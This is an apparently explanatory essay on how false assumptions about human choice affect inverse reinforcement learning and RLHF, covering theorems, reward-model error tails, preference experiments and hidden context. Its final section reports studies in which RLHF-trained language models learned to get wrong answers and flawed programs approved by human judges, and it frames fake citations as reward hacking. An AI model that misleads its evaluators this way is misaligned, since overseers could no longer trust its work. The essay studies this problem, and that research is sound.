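*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality can still rank every policy correctly if it has the wrong β, but not if the assumption is wrong in any other way. Even then, the person's β must be the same for every decision. Suppose the person is attentive when choosing a flat, with a β of 5, and careless when choosing a sandwich, with a β of 1, and the better option is worth 0.5 more in both cases. An algorithm that assumes a β of 1 throughout infers that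 the better flat is worth 2.5 more and the better sandwich 0.5 more. It identifies the better option in both cases, but it would accept the worse sandwich four times to get the better flat, while the person would accept it at most once.

The model can be much less accurate if the algorithm only has to find the best policy. It then works for anyone who has some chance of taking every action and who, in each situation, takes the best action more often than any other. Its formula for how often people make each mistake can be completely wrong. It therefore works for a taxi driver who occasionally errs at random, but not for the news reader whose errors mostly favour the sensational item.

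Under the same definitions, the model of perfect optimality is not robust to any misspecification. Skalse and Abate note that this fits the common intuition that noisy rationality is the safer assumption, and their theorems support that intuition.

### Errors that can ruin the result

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate, the number by which a person multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate explain why with a small environment in which someone can go straight from the start to the end or pass through a middle state on the way. Suppose that the direct route is a job worth 1 to the person, and the detour is a course that costs them 90 now and repays 100 a year later. A person with a discount rate of 0.9 values the course at

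−90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0,

so they usually take the job. At a rate of 0.95, the course would be worth

−90 + 0.95 × 100 = 5.

An algorithm that assumes a discount rate of 0.95 isn't given the cost or the repayment, since these are part of the reward function it has to learn. It infers from how often the person takes the job that the course is worth 1 less than the job. At a rate of 0.95, the course is actually worth 4 more. If 0.95 reflects the person's long-term interests and 0.9 reflects their impatience, a careers adviser built on this algorithm would steer them away from the better option.

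Getting the rate almost right doesn't help if the sums are large enough. With a cost of 9,000 and a repayment of 10,000, the person still values the course at 0, but a rate of 0.901 would make it worth 10. Skalse and Abate prove that an algorithm using a standard model can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error in the discount rate. That is about the distance to an unrelated reward function. Their proof covers all environments except those in which actions don't affect what happens next.

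This result contradicted what Skalse and Abate had expected in 2022. They had shown only that a wrong discount rate rules out an exactly correct ranking, and they presumed that a nearly correct rate would give a nearly correct one. The later result is worrying in practice because designers often pick the rate somewhat arbitrarily, and published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

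Wrong *dynamics*, meaning a wrong account of what each action leads to, can do the same damage. In an example by Skalse and Abate, someone moves around a grid that may be slippery. If it is, trying to move right takes them right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. On the slippery grid, both give an average of 1 for trying to move right, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a grid that isn't slippery, the reward for moving right is 1 under the first function and −1 under the second. An algorithm that wrongly assumes the grid isn't slippery can therefore infer the opposite of what the person wants. Few people have a reward function like the second, and I would worry more about ordinary misunderstandings of how the world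 works.

Their most general theorem covers every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards, including noisy rationality. It shows that however closely real behaviour matches the assumed behaviour, the learned reward function can still be almost the exact opposite of the true one. This is less alarming than it looks, because the proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent. With a β of 1, someone for whom A is worth 0.001 more than B picks A about 50.025% of the time, so a tiny deviation in behaviour is enough to reverse the inferred preference. Hardly anything is at stake for this person, but STARC still counts the mistake as a complete failure because it scales all reward functions to the same size. This objection doesn't apply to the results on discounting and dynamics, where the amounts at stake can be arbitrarily large.

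Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to misspecification and that people should use it cautiously. But their standard is strict, because one bad pair of reward functions fails a model even if the algorithm would do well on nearly all the others. They suggest restricting the set of reward functions the algorithm considers. This could exclude the bad pairs, but it only helps if the true reward function stays in the set.

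### When the damage stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they too begin with a negative result. They describe the reward function by a few unknown parameters, θ, and measure the error in the choice model by its KL divergence from the person's behaviour. *KL divergence* measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is 0 when they are identical. The paper proves that when actions lie on a continuous scale, for any set of observations and any limit on the divergence, some person within that limit would lead the algorithm to estimate θ with more than half of the largest possible squared error.

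In Hong and colleagues' example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether they prefer low or high numbers. The person is noisily rational with one exception. If θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than a noisily rational person to pick a number in one extremely narrow window, say around 0.9. The window can be so narrow that this hardly changes their overall behaviour. If the algorithm observes a choice in that window, it infers a strong preference for high numbers, even though the choice is evidence of a preference for low ones. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think such cases are unlikely in practice.

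For their positive result, they assume that the policies are *strongly log-concave* in θ. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence,

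where c measures how sharply the likelihood of the person's behaviour depends on θ, and the average covers the situations the person actually meets. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most about 0.2. A better choice model then guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The guarantee is weak when c is close to 0, because behaviour then reveals little about θ.

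Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence for particular biases. For a wrong discount rate, it is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (gap between the rates) / [(1 − assumed rate) × (1 − true rate)].

With four actions, a largest reward of 1, and rates of 0.95 and 0.9, this comes to 80. The squared error in θ is then at most 160 / c, which is not a useful limit for a parameter between 0 and 1 unless c is very large. The limit shrinks to 0 as the gap between the rates closes, but it gives little idea of how large the error will be.

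Their experiments suggest that the error is often much smaller. In simulated grids, a traveller could stop at a safe waypoint or continue past lava to a more valuable goal. Some travellers underestimated the risk of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew at most in proportion to the divergence. Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An algorithm that assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong location for the pad, but its estimate improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into its model.

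That is encouraging, with two reservations. The algorithm had to learn only one number, the position of the pad. And the researchers improved its model by moving it straight towards the players' real behaviour, whereas someone improving a model in practice may correct only one of two biases that had been cancelling each other out. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models also led to large errors, and improved models to smaller ones.

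The two pairs of results don't contradict each other. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one value of θ fits the data best, which rules out the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate exploit. In the example of the job and the course, if the designers know that the course costs 90 and repays 100, the algorithm only has to learn what the job is worth. If it assumes a discount rate of 0.95, it infers 6 instead of 1. If it assumes 0.901, it infers 1.1. The error now shrinks with the mistake in the discount rate, because the algorithm can no longer explain the person's choice by inferring a different cost or repayment.

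Skalse and Abate object that most real problems don't have a unique best answer, and that Hong and colleagues mostly don't examine when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem where it fails, and warn that relying on the bound there could be catastrophic. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much designers know in advance. Knowing the form of the reward function makes a false choice model much safer, but a designer who is wrong about the form has made a second false assumption, as with the delivery robot whose model left out the sleeping baby.

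### Small errors in the reward, large regret

A learned reward function can be almost right on all the available data and still lead to terrible behaviour. For this reason, Hong and colleagues analyse only the error in the learned reward. They point out that some environments amplify small differences between the learned and the true reward, so nobody can bound a machine's performance without knowing the environment it will act in.

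Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example with three states. A machine spends a long time in a common state, passes through an intermediate state that it needs to cross, reaches a valuable goal and starts again. At the intermediate state, it can also choose to stay. Suppose the wait in the common state takes 100 steps on average, and the learned reward function gives the intermediate state some credit for being on the way to the goal:

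| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 5 |
| Goal | 100 | 100 |

A full round takes about 102 steps. The machine can keep going round or stay at the intermediate state for ever:

| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round | 99 / 102 ≈ 0.97 | 105 / 102 ≈ 1.03 |
| Stay at the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

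A machine that maximises the learned reward stays at the intermediate state and gets the lowest true average reward possible. Yet the learned reward function would look very accurate on data from someone who does the task well. That person spends only one step in 102 at the intermediate state, so the average error is 6 / 102, or about 0.06, when the goal is worth 100.

Van Roy reports a more general theorem by Marklund, Infanger and himself, due to appear in 2026. Any confusion in the learned reward function between a state's reward and its usefulness for reaching later rewards, however slight, leads to the worst possible result for the machine if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

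A false choice model can easily cause this confusion. In one common form of RLHF, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm assumes that they judge each clip by the sum of its rewards. But people also care about where a clip ends. They may well prefer a clip of a robot moving towards treasure to one of it moving away, even if it reaches the treasure in neither. The algorithm then treats moving towards the treasure as valuable in itself. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. Van Roy thinks the same mistake explains why the system trained in a 2017 experiment climbed to the top of the ladder and stalled. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed a choice model that adds the value of each clip's final state to its rewards. This removes the false assumption, but the algorithm then has to use the same choices to learn rewards and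 values separately.

### Picking the option with the highest score

Optimisation causes trouble even without a special environment, because picking the highest score also favours options whose scores are too high by mistake. Suppose each option has a true value and an error, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system is given only their sum and picks the option with the highest sum.

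Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The expected true value of the chosen option is therefore half the expected winning score:

| Number of options | Winning score | True value of the pick | Highest true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Searching through more options keeps improving the pick, even though the errors are as large as the real differences between options. Regret also grows, from 0.45 with 10 options to 1.13 with 10,000. The winning option's score is twice its true value.

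The result depends on how rare very large errors are. With a normal distribution, they are extremely rare. They are more common with a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a large value falls more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose that true values still follow a normal distribution, but the chance of an error larger than x, in either direction, is 1 / x² for any x above 1. One error in 100 is then larger than 10, and one in 10,000 is larger than 100.

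With 10,000 options, the largest positive error is typically about 85, while the best true value is about 4. The system almost always picks an option with a very large error, whose true value is close to that of a random option. The expected true value of the pick is roughly 0.4 with 100 options, 0.04 with 10,000 and 0.004 with a million. If the errors were normally distributed, it would be about 3.4 with a million options. When errors are heavy-tailed, searching more options beyond a certain point loses the benefit that a smaller search would have provided.

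Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results for a system that accepts any option scoring above a threshold. Suppose errors are heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense), independent of true value, and much more prone to extremes than true value is. Then raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of accepted options back to that of an unselected option. If very large errors are rare enough, as they are with a normal distribution, and true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold makes the average true value of accepted options grow without limit.

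In RLHF, developers usually try to limit the damage by penalising the trained model's KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues show that this may not work if scores are heavy-tailed, because a model can behave almost exactly as before while occasionally producing an output with an extremely high score. With the distribution above, if one in every 1,000 answers had an error over 10,000, the average score would rise by at least 10 for a KL divergence of only about 0.01, though nearly all the answers would be no better than before.

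To find out whether this happens, they examined two open reward models, the learned reward functions used in RLHF. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were approximately normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret, but consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs with very high scores. Using the best input they found 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, but the input is so improbable that this would produce a divergence of about 13. Catastrophic failure of this kind therefore looks unlikely for these two models.

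The test is indirect because the researchers could observe scores but not errors. They argue, though, that light-tailed scores are a strong sign of light-tailed errors. Both models are also small by current standards. I think the independence assumption is the weaker point. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to fail in practice, and it certainly fails if the outputs that mislead a judge tend to be the harmful ones. In that case, selection could push true value below average, however light the tails are.

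### How to judge a theorem with a false assumption

These calculations suggest a procedure for deciding how far to trust a theorem about people when one of its assumptions is false:

1. Write down the assumed model and a more realistic one, and find exactly where they differ. "People are irrational" is too vague to calculate with, but "this person discounts at 0.9 and the algorithm assumes 0.95" is enough.
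2. Decide what the conclusion has to get right. Finding the best action tolerates many more errors than ranking every policy, and a wrong noise level that leaves the ranking intact still distorts how strong the preferences seem.
3. Make the assumption only slightly false and look for the worst result. If the damage doesn't shrink along with the error, a somewhat better model of people won't be enough.
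4. Examine the case that does the damage. A person with a billionfold bias towards one arbitrary number is little reason to reject a theorem, while an impatient person deciding whether to take a course is a good one. If extra knowledge would rule the case out, check that the designers really have that knowledge.
5. Put realistic numbers into any bound. A guarantee that the error is below 160 is worthless if it could never exceed 1.
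6. Calculate the regret in the environment where the machine will act, with as many options as it will search through, and allow for rare, very large errors.
7. Identify the fact about people that would change the answer most, such as their discount rate or whether their errors are independent, and measure it.

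## Testing the assumption on people and repairing it

Researchers can calculate which false assumption about people would do the most harm, but they need an experiment to measure how false it is. Such an experiment is difficult because they can check whether a choice model recovers what people want only if they already know what those people want.

### How to run the test

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that asking people what they want doesn't remove the difficulty. If the same bias distorts both what people do and what they say they want, an algorithm's conclusions can match their reports and still be wrong.

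Researchers therefore supply the reward function themselves. Either they teach people a game with a known score, or they write a program that plays the part of a person and pursues a reward function they chose. The test then has four steps:

1. Collect choices or demonstrations from people who know the score.
2. Give each rival choice model the true reward function and measure how well it predicts the choices.
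3. Hide the reward function and use each model to infer it from the choices.
4. Let a machine pursue each inferred reward function, and measure how well it does by the true one.

The usual measure of how well a model predicts choices is the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. A model that always gives 50% to each of two options has a loss of 0.69, and better models have lower losses.

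Simulated people are inexpensive and supply unlimited data, so they are useful for testing whether an algorithm could cope with a given bias. They can't show whether real people have that bias, how strong it is, or which other biases come with it, because they have only the biases a programmer gave them.

A game with a known score tests how real people turn somebody else's score into choices. A player who knows that a coin is worth one dollar doesn't have to work out whether they want the coin. The experiment can therefore show that a choice model is wrong, but its design assumes that the person has a fixed reward function.

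### Do people add up rewards?

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested RLHF's standard model, in which people judge a clip of behaviour by its summed reward, against the idea that people judge how good the decisions in a clip are. They measure this by the clip's *regret*, the value lost by taking the actions in the clip instead of the best ones available. If every action has a certain result,

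regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from that point.

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and every step has a reward of −1. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other, two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The regret of the first clip is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and that of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If people choose noisily based on regret, about 98% would pick the first clip.

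Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and taught them to drive such a van on a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each step cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

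The standard model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they gave typical probabilities of roughly 54% and 57% to the choices people made. Even the better model left most of the variation unexplained. But a separate check supports the regret model. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed.

The researchers then split the choices into training sets of different sizes. With roughly 20 to 90 choices, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the standard model. With about 180 or more, both models always did, and the regret model was usually slightly ahead. Enough data seemed to make up for the standard model's false assumption, but that data included a second batch of comparisons that Knox and colleagues had collected solely to help this model. Without that batch, it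 produced driving worse than random.

The standard model also has a flaw that more comparisons can't fix. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no comparison, but it can change which policy is best. If the penalty of 1 per step becomes a gain of 1, the van does best by never arriving. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret are always enough to identify the best policies, while choices based on summed reward sometimes aren't. For example, a gamble might offer even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. Someone who reliably prefers the larger sum ranks winning above not playing, and not playing above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. These choices therefore can't show whether the gamble is worth taking, which it is at 11 but not at 9.

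*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret while the algorithm still assumes they judge by summed reward. The algorithm then learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, and treats that as the reward. If it learned these numbers exactly, the mistake would do no harm, because the best action in every situation would score 0 and every other action would score less. But the constant is still undetermined, and a large enough one again rewards the machine for never finishing.

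The regret model also has drawbacks. It assumes that judges can recognise a good decision, which is less likely when they lack expertise. It also takes more computation, because the algorithm has to estimate the best achievable result under every reward function it considers.

### Teaching, or just acting

In an assistance game, a person does best by teaching and the machine does best by expecting to be taught. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is worse for the machine to treat someone who is just doing the task as a teacher, or to treat a teacher as someone who is just doing the task.

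Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to walking on the grass being allowed or forbidden. It then sees a person take the pavement. Someone who is just walking takes either route half the time if the grass is allowed, and always takes the pavement if it is forbidden, so the robot should raise its probability that the grass is forbidden to 2/3. Someone trying to teach the robot would walk on the grass if it were allowed, to show that it is. A robot that assumes the person is teaching therefore becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, and this certainty is unjustified if the person was just walking.

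Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where a person and a machine share a payoff, assuming that the person is teaching is riskier than assuming they aren't, because the first mistake never turns out better than the second. When the person isn't teaching, a machine that assumes they aren't does at least as well as one that assumes they are, because its model of the person is right. When the person is teaching, they choose their lessons to suit a machine that assumes they aren't, so that machine does at least as well as it did when the person wasn't teaching.

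They checked this on recorded demonstrations by 60 people. The players crossed a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. In half the experiment, players were paid only for their own points. In the other half, they also earned whatever a learner would score after watching them, and they tended to visit several safe colours and loop over them.

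The results confirmed the prediction about the two mistakes. Surprisingly, the robot that assumed people were not teaching did slightly better even with players who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. Simulated teachers had given the opposite result, so testing only on simulated people would have led designers to choose the wrong robot.

Part of the reason is that people differ. The teaching model was a better fit than the simpler model for only 70.0% of the people trying to teach. But when Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the robot that expected to be taught still performed better, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways.

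Giving the robot a more accurate model of the players didn't help either. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals. Here are nine people with one of two goals, and what they did:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people with goal X | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Six people with goal Y | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The first model matches these proportions exactly. The second incorrectly has people with goal Y taking action 2 two thirds of the time and action 3 one third. The observed actions are four times as probable under the first model. But only action 2 is ambiguous about a person's goal. Given that action, the first model assigns X and Y equal probability, while the second assigns Y a higher probability, and two of the three people who took it did have goal Y. The joint probability of the nine true goals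 is therefore 0.125 under the first model and 0.148 under the second.

The less accurate model does better because the algorithm also wrongly assumes that both goals are equally common, and the two errors partly cancel. With the right starting probabilities, the accurate model would do just as well. Since a real system will usually contain several false assumptions, researchers can't stop the test once they know which model predicts best.

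### Writing a better model

When a choice model fails the test, researchers can write a better one by hand (as Knox and colleagues did), have software learn one from data, or change the questions and training they give until people's choices fit the original model.

Chan and colleagues used simulations to find out how much a correct hand-written model can help. They altered the equation that defines optimal planning one part at a time to produce eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control over random events. They gave an algorithm the correct model of each bias and measured how well the algorithm inferred the reward function.

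The researchers expected optimal behaviour to reveal the most about a person's reward function. But in small random environments, seven of the eight biases, at some strength, made behaviour more informative than optimal behaviour. A simulation of a driver merging into traffic shows why. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way however much they care about speed. One who plans only three steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if they care a lot about speed, and merges normally otherwise. With four possible reward functions, the algorithm gave the true one a typical probability of 0.50 for the short-sighted driver and 0.25 for the far-sighted one, which is no better than guessing.

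The benefit depends on having the right model. When the algorithm assumed noisy rationality and the simulated person had some other bias, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. In many cases, it did much better when it modelled the right kind of bias, even without the exact strength. But somebody has to identify the kind of bias, and real people have a mixture of biases, some of which psychologists may not have discovered.

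### Learning the model from data

It would be convenient if software could discover people's biases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A noisily rational model can't distinguish between a student who underestimated the work and one who wanted to finish even later. Software that had data on how the student planned many other tasks might detect that they always underestimate the work.

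Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning both the planner and the rewards from behaviour alone, so Shah's team added one of two assumptions. In one version, the network first learns from tasks where the person's rewards are known. In the other, it starts out as an optimal planner and adjusts from there. Both versions also assume that the person plans the same way in every task.

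They tested the network on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around small grids: an optimal planner, five biased ones, and a noisy version of each. The table shows the average true reward, across all 12, that a machine earned by pursuing the inferred reward function.

| How the network models the person | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes optimal choices | 67.0% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% |
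| Learns, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns with neither assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the person's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, and learning with no assumption about the person's competence failed almost completely, as the theorem would suggest. But a neural network only plans approximately. When the simulated person was optimal, exact planning earned 98.1% of the best possible reward, while the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning biases.

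The paper's detailed results favour learning more than its summary suggests. The exact planner did better with all six simulated people whose choices had no random noise. With five of the six noisy ones it did worse than the network trained on known rewards, sometimes far worse, and it averaged only 71.9% overall. Real people are noisy, so the noisy cases are the more relevant ones. The greater obstacle to learning is that no real person could supply enough data. Each network received 8,000 complete policies from one simulated person, and the most successful version was also given the true rewards behind 7,000 of them.

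### Changing the questions instead of the model

Chan and colleagues end with the odd suggestion that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, because short-sighted behaviour can be so revealing. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested a general version of this idea by keeping the algorithm's assumption and trying to make it true.

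They used the delivery game again and tried three interventions. One displayed each clip's summed reward or regret beside it, which is possible only when the designers already know the reward function. Another taught people to calculate one of these quantities and use it to choose. The simplest only replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" Some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to evoke summed reward, and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to evoke regret.

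| Intervention | Intended model | People (changed / control) | Choices fitted the model better | Learned rewards improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, got worse |
| Teach it | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then switch to a new game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
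| Teach it, then switch to a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The way people choose can clearly be influenced. But the groups were small, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged the last column by eye from graphs. In the new game, teaching regret didn't change how closely people followed the regret model, yet the learned rewards improved, so something other than better conformity, perhaps chance, must have caused the improvement.

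The failure in the third row matters most because it shows that an assumption can be made true and still be a bad one to learn from. People learned to choose by summed reward, the algorithm assumed they did, and the learned reward function still got worse. The researchers attribute this to information that choices based on summed reward leave out, the problem Knox and colleagues had described. Yet they write in their conclusion that all the training improved the learned rewards.

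Training also takes effort. People who had learned to calculate regret before moving to the new game reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards. Changing the question takes almost no effort, but it is hard to get the intended effect. In a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up, including by luck. Instead, the change moved people significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions, which a different question was meant to do.

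### Repair, or a different target?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their method changes how a person expresses their reward function but not the function itself. In their experiments this is true by design, because they told the players what everything was worth. A player who switches from judging by summed reward to judging by regret still wants the van to earn as much as possible.

Outside a game, people have no assigned reward function. The designers of a recommender could ask a reader "Which of these do you want to open?" or "Which would you be glad to have read?" The reader may choose a sensational item when asked the first question and an informative one when asked the second. If the reader has one stable preference and the first wording triggers an impulse, the second wording repairs the assumption. But if the reader wants both entertainment and information, the second wording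 leaves out the desire for entertainment, and the designers have changed what the system learns to pursue. The choice model would fit the new answers equally well in either case.

Two questions can also reveal different facts about the same person. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that a machine would learn from summed reward that winning a lottery is better than losing, and from regret that buying the ticket was a mistake. Both are true, and the researchers suggest collecting answers to both kinds of question. That seems safer than training everyone to answer only one kind, since it records where the answers differ.

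The same worry applies to chatbots, although the models tested in the van game mostly coincide when people compare single answers instead of series of actions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite 2024 and 2025 studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. They also cite a 2025 study in which Buyl and colleagues found that raters have wide discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and use it differently. D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude in a 2026 paper that collecting preferences is a form of survey design. On that view, no question neutrally measures what people want, so developers should at least decide deliberately whether they are asking raters what they like or how a chatbot should behave.

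A reasonable check is to ask people afterwards, in ordinary words and with time to think, whether they endorse what the system learned. If training has only helped them express themselves, they should endorse it at least as often as untrained people do. The check assumes that reflection is a better guide than the original answers. This assumption is normative, but it is already part of the definition of the target.

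### Context that the reward model cannot see

Every player in the van game had the same score, so these experiments leave out disagreement about what is worth wanting. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies such disagreement as a case of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or mood.

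Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to university. The company asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. The average gain is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving the information out. The reward model is trained on the answers without data on income, so it learns to give higher scores to responses that omit the information.

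Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks options by *Borda count*, a well-known voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The score depends mostly on how often people prefer an option, not on how strongly they prefer it. If hidden context affects every option in the same way, the ranking still matches the ranking by average value. In general the two can differ, and no algorithm can always recover average value from comparisons alone.

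In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about this work, Hadfield-Menell (2023) illustrates the problem with options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 is worth its number to everyone. Each option from 0.8 up is worth twice its number to half the people and nothing to the rest, so its average value is still its number. The option at 1 therefore has the highest average value. But half the people rank it below everything under 0.8, which gives it a Borda count of 0.55, the same as the option at 0.45. The learned scores peak just below 0.8.

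Voting rules such as the Borda count also give annotators who understand them a reason to misreport their preferences, because doing so can sometimes get them a result they prefer.

The proposed repair, *distributional preference learning*, is a better hand-written model. The reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, and a wide range suggests that people judged by different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models without labels showing which standard each annotator had used, then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

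| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the score that, according to the model, an answer has only a 1% chance of falling below. It penalises answers that some annotators would have liked and others rejected. When answers were compared by average score, the new model preferred harmful ones more often than the standard model did, so the protection came from the caution and not from the better description of people. Caution suits this dataset because the disagreement is about harm. In the Pell Grant example, the same rule could rank the information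 even lower, since most users mildly dislike it.

Hadfield-Menell considers detection the main use of the method. When the scores for an answer vary widely, developers should look at the data and try to record the missing context. For a news reader, they might record whether each choice came from midnight scrolling or from an unhurried answer to a question, so the model can learn separate scores for the two situations.

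## Preferences about systems more capable than their judges

The players in the van game could see the whole map and knew what every coin and sheep was worth. Wrong choice models still did damage there, but researchers could measure the damage. People who judge a system more capable than themselves can't check its work, and they lack facts that their preferences depend on. They may have no preference yet about what the system proposes, and the system may change the preferences they do have. Nobody can safely use trial and error to find out how wrong the choice model has become.

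### When looking right is easier than being right

Suppose a judge approves every correct answer and notices a wrong one with probability d. If the system is right with probability a, its approval rate is

a + (1 − a) × (1 − d).

Raising accuracy by one percentage point raises approval by d points. Getting one more of every hundred wrong answers past the judge raises it by 1 − a points. On an easy task where a and d are both 0.9, these gains are 0.9 and 0.1 points, so the system gains far more by being right. On a hard task where a is 0.5 and d is 0.3, they are 0.3 and 0.5 points. If both improvements are equally easy to learn, training on the hard task favours more convincing mistakes. A choice model that treats the judge's errors as random noise leaves out this effect, because in such a model the system can't influence the errors.

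Citations are an everyday example. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people must check an answer's citations to tell whether it is sourced or only looks sourced, and that developers skip this laborious step when they collect preferences.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in people. They trained small language models to choose between two answers to a question about a story and argue for their choice. They also trained small language models to write programs that solve puzzles. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

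| Task, and the reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers people approved, before and after RLHF | All judging errors, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward fitted to verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Stories, reward fitted to general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

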